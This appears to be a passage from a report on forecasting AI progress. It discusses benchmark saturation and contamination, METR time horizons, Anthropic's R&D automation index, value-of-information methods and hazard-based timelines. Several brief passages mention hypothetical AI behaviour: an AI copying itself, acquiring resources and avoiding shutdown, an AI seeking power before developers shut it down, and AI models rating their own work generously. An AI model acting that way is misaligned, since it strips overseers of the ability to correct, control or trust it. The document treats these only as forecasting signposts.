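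Both camps on the capability crux expect test scores to keep rising, so another high score does little to settle the argument. They disagree about whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more will handle unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long, multi-step problems. Success at these would be strong evidence in favour of today's methods.

The diffusion crux is harder to settle. Researchers who tracked workers in Denmark found minimal economic effects from AI through early 2024. This is what we would expect if the economy will always absorb AI slowly, but also if it is in the early stage of a "productivity J-curve", when firms spend years reorganising before a new technology raises productivity. The Danish result therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 and does little to distinguish the two. The RAND group accepts that evidence may not resolve this crux gradually.

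To follow these disagreements, the group proposes five domains of indicators:

| Domain | What to monitor | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Capability crux |
| R&D automation | Share of AI research and engineering that AI does, and its part in new research directions | Takeoff crux |
| Economic utility | Productivity, depth of adoption and national statistics | Diffusion crux |
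| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with computing power | Capability crux |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of tests relevant to cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operations | National security |

The group also rates how robust various signals are. It rates trends in computing power and capital investment high, and predictions of specific dates low. Robust here means consistent and independent, but not necessarily diagnostic. Companies could go on building larger data centres for some time whether the extra computing power leads to AGI or soon stops helping.

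Sarma and colleagues would use their indicators to structure continuing assessment, and they warn against treating them as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

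Yet they also propose two thresholds as triggers for governments to reassess long timelines: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. This is partly compatible with the warning, because reassessing commits a government to much less than acting does. But vague thresholds cause trouble in both cases. If officials disagree about whether AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research, they will also disagree about whether to reassess.

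This tension may come partly from the group's use of language models to draft the report. The researchers say they had to correct repetition and inconsistent terminology, among other faults, in the models' drafts. But people also often write summaries that make firmer claims than the chapters they summarize.

### How AI signposts lose their meaning

Many AI signposts are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A score can distinguish scenarios well when a forecaster chooses it but be almost useless by the deadline.

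Benchmarks often saturate, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. The benchmark saturated in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Earlier that year, Sarma and colleagues still listed FrontierMath among the tests on which models were well below expert level. A near-perfect score is now likely under every scenario, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

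Those two scores are not strictly comparable, because some of the original problems were faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems instead of 50. The revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in software, had similar trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six of the benchmark's 500 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which is called contamination. Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so a forecaster who sees scores level off cannot tell whether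 ability has levelled off too.

Contamination can make a benchmark score much less informative. Suppose a certain score has a 10% chance under slow progress, 40% under continued progress and 80% under fast progress if models have not seen the questions. Suppose also that when a model's ability alone would not reach that score, there is a 40% chance that contamination lifts it there. The chance of the score then rises to 46% under slow progress (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), 64% under continued progress and 88% under fast progress. The likelihood ratio between fast and slow progress falls from 8 to 1.9. Seeing the score would then raise the probability of fast progress from 20% to 28%, instead of to 41%.

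Developers can also tailor a system to a test without having seen the questions. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a public leaderboard. This version differed substantially from the one Meta released. This is an example of Goodhart's law: once people use a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge. The benchmark places a model in interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gave the same model scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September.

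The foundation had used two harnesses, which are the software that runs a model during a test. The lower score came from its standard harness, which it treats as the fair comparison between companies. The higher one came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. Those features may really improve what the whole system can do. But if a forecaster had chosen "over 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" as a signpost, she would also have needed to name the harness for anyone to tell whether it had happened.

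### When METR runs out of tasks

METR calculates its time horizon from tasks for which it knows how long people take. The result is easy to understand, but the length of the longest tasks limits what METR can measure, and estimates are uncertain well before that limit. In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, reported an upper limit of more than 20 hours for this estimate, which METR attributed to limited test data. At 80% success, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes.

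METR's revisions can also change its time-horizon estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, about half an hour more than METR's December estimate. A correction in March then cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A model that had not changed could therefore have passed a five-hour signpost in January and fallen below it in March.

By May, METR had given Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose slow progress would produce a horizon of 20 hours by the end of the year and fast progress would produce 100. METR would have to report "at least 16 hours" in both cases, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

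A forecaster can keep using the measure for longer by switching to the 80% horizon, which was about three hours in May. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would also reach 16 hours by early 2027, so the switch would extend the measure's usefulness by less than a year.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so longer tasks would not remove every doubt. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from 80,000 Hours, lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure this gap with simulated vending machines, and with a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If AI can become very good at clean tasks while still struggling with messy ones, long time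 horizons will appear even in scenarios where AGI is far away.

### AI's share of AI research

One of the RAND indicators, AI's share of AI research, should be highly diagnostic. AI cannot greatly speed up its own development without doing much of the work, so a large share should appear before or during a takeoff driven by such a speedup. If progress stalls, the share may never become large. Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI accelerates AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. But the best data on it, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belong to the laboratories.

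How informative a signpost is depends a lot on what a laboratory counts. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026. Research did not necessarily go five times as fast, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of a project's time, and AI makes 80% of that writing instantaneous. The project still takes 80% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.25 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

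In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. None of the work was at AL5.

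That rise is weaker evidence of a takeoff than it first appears. Anthropic had also found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, and the two findings are compatible because the index measures who does the work, not how quickly the models improve. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may need to automate more research just to keep up their present pace, for instance if each advance takes more effort than the one before. In that case, the share would rise whether progress sped up or continued at its present pace.

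The index is also hard to check because Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If newer models document their work more fully or rate it more generously, the index could rise without any change in the research.

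METR's outside assessment, which contributed to the AI Futures Project's November revision, gives a better view of the acceleration. METR had access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks, from August to October. Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The true figure could be on either side of 2, so the result hardly contradicts Anthropic's earlier finding, but a forecaster who chose "twofold acceleration" as a signpost still could not say whether it had happened.

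METR disagreed more clearly with Anthropic's public risk report of August, which it thought understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders had underestimated the acceleration partly because public models alone would have given them weaker evidence of it.

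METR considered informal staff polls very weak evidence. In these polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Employees can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In an earlier METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

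The 1.9 figure may be too high. Infobae reports that METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers cannot weigh these points themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

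Forecasters reacted to the assessment very differently, as Bayes' rule would suggest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made only minor changes to his views because he already believed that progress was accelerating. He reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A figure near 2 is a much larger surprise for someone with that forecast and should lead to a larger revision.

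Anthropic also had incentives in both directions. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome fast progress. But its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed. These incentives don't imply that Anthropic distorted its data, but an organisation should not be the only one measuring a signpost that it has to act on.

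Using several measures might help, because they can make up for each other's weaknesses, but only if their errors have different causes. astrangeattractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes proposals to track how researchers spend their time and how companies divide research spending between capital and labour. These measures are not independent if one company supplies all the records and its own model interprets them. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If these evaluators applied the same scale at rival laboratories, forecasters could also tell whether the rise from under 1% to 26% is specific to Anthropic.

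## How signposts are found, ranked and turned into forecasting questions

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update once a signpost appears, but a forecaster must still choose which signposts to watch. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to make that choice systematic. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Conditional Trees*. They asked experts for early signs of a distant event, turned the answers into forecasting questions, and ranked the questions by how much a forecaster would learn from them.

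A conditional tree starts with the current probability of the distant event and branches at earlier events that would change that probability. The researchers call the question of whether the distant event will happen the ultimate question. Theirs was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The same method would work for an AI timeline, with "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" as the ultimate question.

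### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or on risks to human survival, and three were superforecasters, generalists with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Each interviewee first estimated the chance of extinction. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date and would make them much more worried. They chose the best suggestion, described it in more detail, and said what their estimate would be if it happened. They repeated this for two later dates. The interviewers had planned to use 2030, 2050 and 2070 for everyone, but these dates worked poorly for people with short AI timelines, so they began letting interviewees choose their own.

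Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%, while the median expert in an earlier tournament run by the Institute put it at 3%. The questions therefore mostly reflect what experts worried about extinction would look for.

Few people can invent a precise forecasting question during an interview, so a separate team wrote the 75 questions afterwards. One interviewee imagined many people losing control over some important part of their lives to AI. The team turned this into a question for 2030 that resolves as "yes" if any of several thresholds is met, such as AI systems keeping at least 1% of a country's people from their money for a year, or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

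The writers noted that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over possible financial crime in 2019/20. One percent of the British population is under 700,000 people. If AI systems made such decisions and the freezes lasted a year, the question might come close to resolving as "yes" without anything the interviewee would have found alarming. The writers looked for false positives like this, and for false negatives, in every draft. They also considered how easy each question would be to resolve and how much effort it would take to forecast.

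### Calculating the value of information

The Institute uses "value of information" to mean the amount by which learning the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast of interest. It measures changes in belief, whether or not anyone would act on them.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Her indicator is that an AI completes a month-long software project without help by the end of 2027, which she thinks is 20% likely. If this happens, her forecast will rise to 26%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 6%. The average of her two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is:

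0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2% + 4.8% = 10%

This average has to equal her present forecast. If it came to 12%, she would already expect to raise her forecast, so she should raise it today.

The rule also means that three of the numbers determine the fourth. The researchers asked each person for the probability of extinction, the probability of the indicator, and the probability of extinction if the indicator occurred, which together gave the probability of extinction without the indicator. Some combinations of answers were impossible. For example, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, an indicator 20%, and extinction after that indicator 10% has contradicted herself, because the chance of both happening is 0.2 × 10% = 2%, which is more than her 1% for extinction overall. This is another instance of the conjunction fallacy. The superforecasters, though chosen for their skill with probabilities,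 often struggled with this at first, and the survey prompted them to revise inconsistent answers.

The average change is always zero, so a measure of information has to count the size of each change and ignore its direction. McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For an ultimate question U and an indicator C:

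VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

They then divide this by the most that anyone could learn, which is the value of being told the answer to U itself:

Maximum VOI = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q), where q = P(U)

The result is a percentage of the forecaster's present uncertainty. The table applies the formula to the example and to two other invented indicators.

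| Indicator | Chance | Forecast if it occurs | Forecast if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long software project | 20% | 26% | 6% | 8.9% |
| Dramatic but very unlikely event | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Even odds, but weak evidence | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% |

The dramatic event would nearly settle the question, but the chance of seeing it is only one in a thousand, and not seeing it would barely change the forecast. As a signpost, it is worth about a sixteenth as much as the software project.

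An unlikely indicator can still rank high if the event being forecast is also unlikely. One superforecaster in the study gave extinction a 0.1% chance and AI locking people out of their affairs by 2030 a 0.5% chance, but put the chance of extinction at 10% if the lockout happened. The indicator captured 25% of the maximum for this forecaster. The lockout accounted for half of the total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), so even learning that it had not happened would have halved the estimate. In the invented example, the dramatic event accounts for less than a hundredth of the forecaster's 10%.

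### Which questions ranked highest

Answering all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters, all sceptical of AI risk, first spent about a minute on each. Five people who knew the worried experts' views well also ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The researchers used both sets of judgments to choose 11 questions for a longer survey, including two picked at random from those both groups had ranked low. They added two questions from Metaculus. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, and 11 worried experts each answered a few. The researchers later surveyed the superforecasters on two more interview questions and eight more from forecasting websites.

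| Indicator, and date | Average chance (superforecasters) | Share of maximum VOI (superforecasters) | Share of maximum VOI (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge the response ineffective, 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
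| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power, 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible at low cost, 2030 | 39% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, but safety is hard and politicians pay little attention, 2070 | 38% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AGI exists that appears to be aligned with human intentions, 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Machines match human intelligence, 2040 (from Metaculus) | 53% | 0.1% | 4.2% |

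The order of this table should carry little weight. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two questions within either group. Most of the lockout question's average comes from the superforecaster who got 25% from it. The other seven average about 0.5%, which would move the question from second place to the middle of the table.

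If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried. The groups would react differently because they expect AI to develop in different ways. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI is probably a world without any AGI.

The experts' answers suggest that little can be learned from near-term questions. Questions about 2030 averaged 0.6% of their maximum, compared with 5.9% for questions about later years. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample was only 11 people.

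### Comparison with popular forecasting questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, another forecasting website. The popular questions included whether an AI will win a well-known bet about the Turing test, whether robots will succeed at the robot football competition RoboCup, and whether a language model will play good chess. Nine of the 13 interview questions captured more of the maximum than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were 11 times as informative, but this difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.10).

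The comparison favours the interview questions in two ways. The same eight superforecasters had already helped to choose the most promising of them in the one-minute round. The researchers chose the rival questions for popularity, but people like to forecast things that are interesting in themselves, and nobody had designed those questions to be early signs of extinction. Leaving out the single 25% answer would also reduce the ratio from nine to about six, by a rough calculation.

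Even a ratio of six would be a large improvement, and the interviews also turned up neglected subjects. About 20% of the researchers' topic labels for the interview questions concerned harm caused by AI, compared with 7% for questions on the websites. But the work took two dozen interviews, months of question writing and hours of each forecaster's time. The researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models for part of the work.

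The greatest weakness is that the superforecasters only predicted how they would update if a given event happened, and nobody yet knows whether they were right. The researchers propose asking them again once questions begin to resolve in 2030.

People's views can change a lot for reasons other than the chosen signposts. When seven of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey in early 2024, two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. On average, the group had predicted a smaller change for every indicator in the table except the first two. The two forecasters may have raised their estimates because of events since the previous summer, or because they had thought through scenarios, which is known to inflate probabilities.

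### Why people still disagree after the evidence arrives

The Institute also used questions like these to study a disagreement about AI risk. In April and May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 participants, in which people with opposing views worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later described the work in a scientific journal. The worried group gave about a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave about 0.1%.

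The experts spent a median of 31 hours reading and debating, and the superforecasters 80 hours, but neither group moved much towards the other. They did find some questions that mattered to both sides, such as whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would worry more, and if not, the worried group would worry less. By the participants' own forecasts, answering even one of the best near-term questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

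Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose two forecasters agree on how likely an indicator is. Each one's possible future forecasts, weighted by probability, average to their present forecast, so the difference between them also averages to the present difference. If one outcome would narrow the gap, the other would have to widen it. An indicator can therefore be very informative to both forecasters without being expected to bring them closer together.

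The result changes if they disagree about how likely the indicator is. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 20% and thinks the indicator is 80% likely. She would raise her risk estimate to 23% if it occurred and lower it to 8% if it didn't. Ben puts the risk at 1% and gives the indicator only a 5% chance. He would raise his estimate to 10.5% or lower it to 0.5%. The gap between them, now 19 points, would shrink to 12.5 points if the indicator occurred and to 7.5 if it didn't, because either outcome would be one that Anna or Ben had thought unlikely.

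Two people who want to settle an argument about AI timelines should therefore look for things they predict differently over the next few years. If they can't find any, new evidence will not help them much until the later part of the forecast. A government whose advisers were in that position would have to choose a policy while they still disagreed, though each adviser could learn from the signposts.

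The two groups' forecasts were closer when they considered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this agreement. It suggests that part of the argument is about how soon AI will become dangerous, though the wider definition of harm makes these forecasts hard to compare with the shorter-term ones.

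The worried group also said that a series of escalating AI disasters would lower their estimates of existential risk, presumably because people would respond. In the conditional trees study, by contrast, experts said that AI locking people out of their affairs would nearly double their estimates. The small samples may explain the difference, but a question about a disaster is easier to interpret if it also covers how people respond, as the question about a million deaths does.

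### Question clusters

The answer to a single question rarely confirms or rules out a scenario. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock (2020) proposed connecting scenarios to forecasting through clusters of questions, whose answers together give an early indication of which future is emerging.

In the bookkeeping example, a cluster of questions about a sudden spread of AI bookkeepers might include whether an insurer will cover their mistakes, whether large accounting firms will halve their intake of trainees, and whether a tax authority will accept returns that no human has signed. A recession could also reduce the intake of trainees, and a reckless insurer might offer the policy anyway. But if all three happened within a year, they would be hard to explain without AI bookkeepers.

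Questions in a cluster usually share causes, so their effects can't simply be multiplied. In the Institute's follow-up survey, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four highly ranked questions: the million deaths, the lockout, the power-seeking AI and the pathogens. If all four happened, their estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before. Multiplying the average updates they had given for each question separately would yield a factor of more than 1,000, which is impossible when the risk starts near 1%. A few extreme answers inflate those separate averages, but overlap between the questions presumably also contributes to the gap.

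Asking about every combination avoids this error but soon becomes impractical. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024.

### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman (2026) build on the same idea in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper by RAND and Metaculus. Their method has five steps, which a tax authority worried about AI bookkeepers could follow like this:

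1. **Scoping.** The team agrees on the topic, the purpose, the period and who will use the results. The tax authority wants to know whether it should rewrite its rules on AI-prepared returns before 2029.
2. **Decomposition.** Planners write scenarios in the usual way, then break them down into drivers, subdrivers and signals. If one driver is firms' trust in AI accounts, a subdriver might be who pays for mistakes, and a signal might be an insurer offering cover. The team turns the signals into forecasting questions and keeps those with a high value of information.
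3. **Mapping.** The team arranges the questions by signal and driver, so that officials can see which part of a scenario each one concerns.
4. **Reintegration and tracking.** As forecasts change, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising answer prompts it to re-examine the assumptions behind them.
5. **Resolution and repetition.** The team briefs policymakers in time for their next round of planning and then repeats the process.

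The fourth step requires a good forecast of the signal and estimates of how likely the signal is under each scenario. If forecasters give the insurance policy a 60% chance, the tax authority can't tell what this means for its scenarios without those estimates.

In the earlier insurance example, those chances gave a 39% overall chance that an insurer would offer cover. The probability of fast progress, then 20%, would rise to 41% if an insurer offered cover and fall to about 7% if none did. If the forecast that an insurer will offer cover rises to 60%, the new probability of fast progress is 0.6 × 41% + 0.4 × 7%, or about 27%. This assumes that the news behind the rise affects the scenarios only through insurance. If insurers have become more willing to offer cover because AI made fewer mistakes in a trial, the trial is also direct evidence of fast progress, and 27% is too low.

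Agachi and her co-authors present the method as exploratory. They ask how combining scenarios with forecasting could help policymakers, but don't measure whether it has. The method is a proposal until someone compares its results with those of ordinary scenario planning or forecasting alone. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, another RAND paper, also recommends adding forecasting to techniques analysts already use, including scenario planning.

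Tracking scenarios for years requires an organisation that lasts that long, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which did the work on the method, has since closed. According to RAND, 3,433 people had made over 200,000 forecasts on its website and its predecessors', and 298 of the 409 published questions had been scored.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

A signpost for 2030 should not depend entirely on one website, organisation or person. Some of the Institute's questions named individuals. One would resolve as "yes" if the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he was at least 90% confident that AI meeting his definition of an advanced, planning, strategically aware system existed. If Carlsmith was unavailable, a panel would decide.

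A typical sentence in an AI scenario is "By the late 2020s, AI agents are doing weeks of programming work on their own." Two people could read the same news in 2028 and disagree about whether this had come true. A version that someone could settle might be "By December 31, 2028, will METR have published a 50% task-completion time horizon of at least 80 hours for any AI model?" The rules for settling it would need to cover the following points.

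| Part | Rule | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Date | METR must publish the figure by the end of December 31, 2028, UTC | Arguments about what counts as "the late 2020s" |
| Source | Only METR's own publications count | A company announces a figure that nobody has checked |
| Threshold | The central estimate must be at least 80 hours, or two working weeks; "at least 80 hours" counts, but "at least 60 hours" doesn't | METR reports only a lower limit |
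| Revisions | The latest figure published by the deadline counts | A correction moves a model back below the threshold |
| Fallback | If METR has stopped publishing horizons, or says it cannot measure 80 hours, three referees named in advance decide from other published tests by March 31, 2029 | The source disappears or runs out of tasks |

The referees also need a rule. They could decide by majority vote whether any model succeeds on at least half of a set of software tasks that take skilled people 80 hours.

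Cancelling the question if METR couldn't measure the answer would be simpler but would bias the results. METR is most likely to run out of sufficiently long tasks if AI improves quickly. Cancelling would then remove the question in the scenario it was meant to detect, and the remaining questions would make progress look slower than it was.

The new question is also narrower than the original sentence, because an AI could pass the threshold on METR's tidy tasks and still need constant help in a real company. A forecaster who cares about this difference could add a second question about work in companies and treat the two as a cluster. If she is already almost certain of a "yes", she should choose a higher threshold or an earlier date.

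## Dividing a long horizon into dated periods

A forecaster may get no feedback for two years on a question with a deadline in December 2028. She can learn sooner by using a chunked horizon, which is a long forecast period split into shorter dated periods, each with its own checkable predictions. For example, a forecast that runs to 2040 might have checks at the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The horizon in this section is a stretch of calendar time, whereas METR's task-completion time horizon is the length of a task that an existing AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that length by fitting a logistic curve to each AI's results, which gives the AI's chance of success at any task length.

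### Hazard and survival

The hazard of a period is the chance that an event arrives in that period if it has not arrived before. Survival is the chance that the event has still not arrived when the period ends. If h₁ is the hazard of the first period, h₂ of the second, and so on:

Survival after n periods = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Chance of arrival in period n = (survival after period n − 1) × hₙ

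Suppose a forecaster gives AGI yearly hazards of 5%, 10%, 20% and 20%.

| Year | Hazard | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 17.1% | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 13.7% | 45.3% | 54.7% |

Adding up the four hazards would give 55%, which is too high because each one applies only if AGI has not already arrived.

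If the first two years pass without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the last two is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Her forecast for the end of year four should therefore fall from 45% to 36%, even though her hazard estimates have not changed. If she still says 45%, she has raised the hazard of each remaining year from 20% to about 26%. New evidence might justify the increase, for instance several signposts of fast progress, but she should be aware that she has made it.

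A forecast date can also keep receding without any error in logic. With a constant hazard of 4% a year, the median is always about 17 years away, however many years have passed. Forecasters who kept placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead might have held a view like this, though probably few thought of it that way.

Converting a published distribution into hazards helps show how much we could learn about the forecast in the next few years. The expert panel that gave 2050 as its median year, if AGI arrives before 2100, put the overall chance at roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. That is an average hazard of about 1.6% a year until 2039 and 2.6% a year from then until 2050. If 2027 passes without AGI, these experts will have learned almost nothing about their forecast. To test it that year, they would need to predict other events that could plausibly go either way.

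### Working backwards from a predicted date

A forecaster can often work back from a predicted date to the earlier events it implies. Ryan Greenblatt does this in detail in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research in November 2025. In March 2025, Anthropic had written that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, but it had named few earlier events that people could use to judge the prediction.

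Greenblatt first had to interpret Anthropic's prediction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer and to work alone for weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred from this that powerful AI could, almost entirely without humans, advance AI research at least as fast as people do, carry out the remote scientific work of any given company in most fields, and perform the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027.

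Anthropic's confidence was also unclear. It wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but in its formal submission to the American government it wrote only that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Greenblatt assumed a probability of about 50%. A commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suspected that the prediction was a slightly outdated company position that nobody had officially withdrawn.

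Greenblatt based the intermediate steps on the dated story in *AI 2027*, which reaches a similar level of AI in September 2027. He judged that progress in October 2025 matched June 2025 in the story, so he compressed the story's remaining 27 months to about 60% of their length to fit the 17 months before March 2027. The table compares the resulting timeline with the nearest later estimates.

| Date | What the timeline requires | Nearest estimate |
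|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast | Somewhat less |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.6 times; tasks of about 5 hours (early April) |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times; tasks of two weeks | 2 times, for coding (August) |
| September 2026 | 5 times; tasks of many months | AI leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August) |
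| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | AI does all AI research and development | |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | |

Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80% of the time, which is far short of doing all of a company's engineering. He also expected AI to do worse on a company's own messy tasks than on METR's. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might speed up by only 70%, because it also depends on research ideas, experiments and computing power. He thought powerful AI could arrive one to four years after engineering was automated.

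He also wrote that if the timeline held through June 2026, he would raise the 6% to about 15% and move his median for full automation of AI research to around mid-2029. If 2026 instead went as he expected, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast by December, he would shift his forecast slightly later.

### What has happened since

Progress in early 2026 was slower than the timeline required but faster than Greenblatt had expected. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he put the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in early April. He also estimated that Anthropic's best internal model could handle tasks of about five hours, compared with the timeline's day-long tasks. The real gap was smaller than these figures suggest, because his estimate is based on how long a task would take an engineer who knows the code, while the timeline's is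 based on a capable newcomer, who would take longer.

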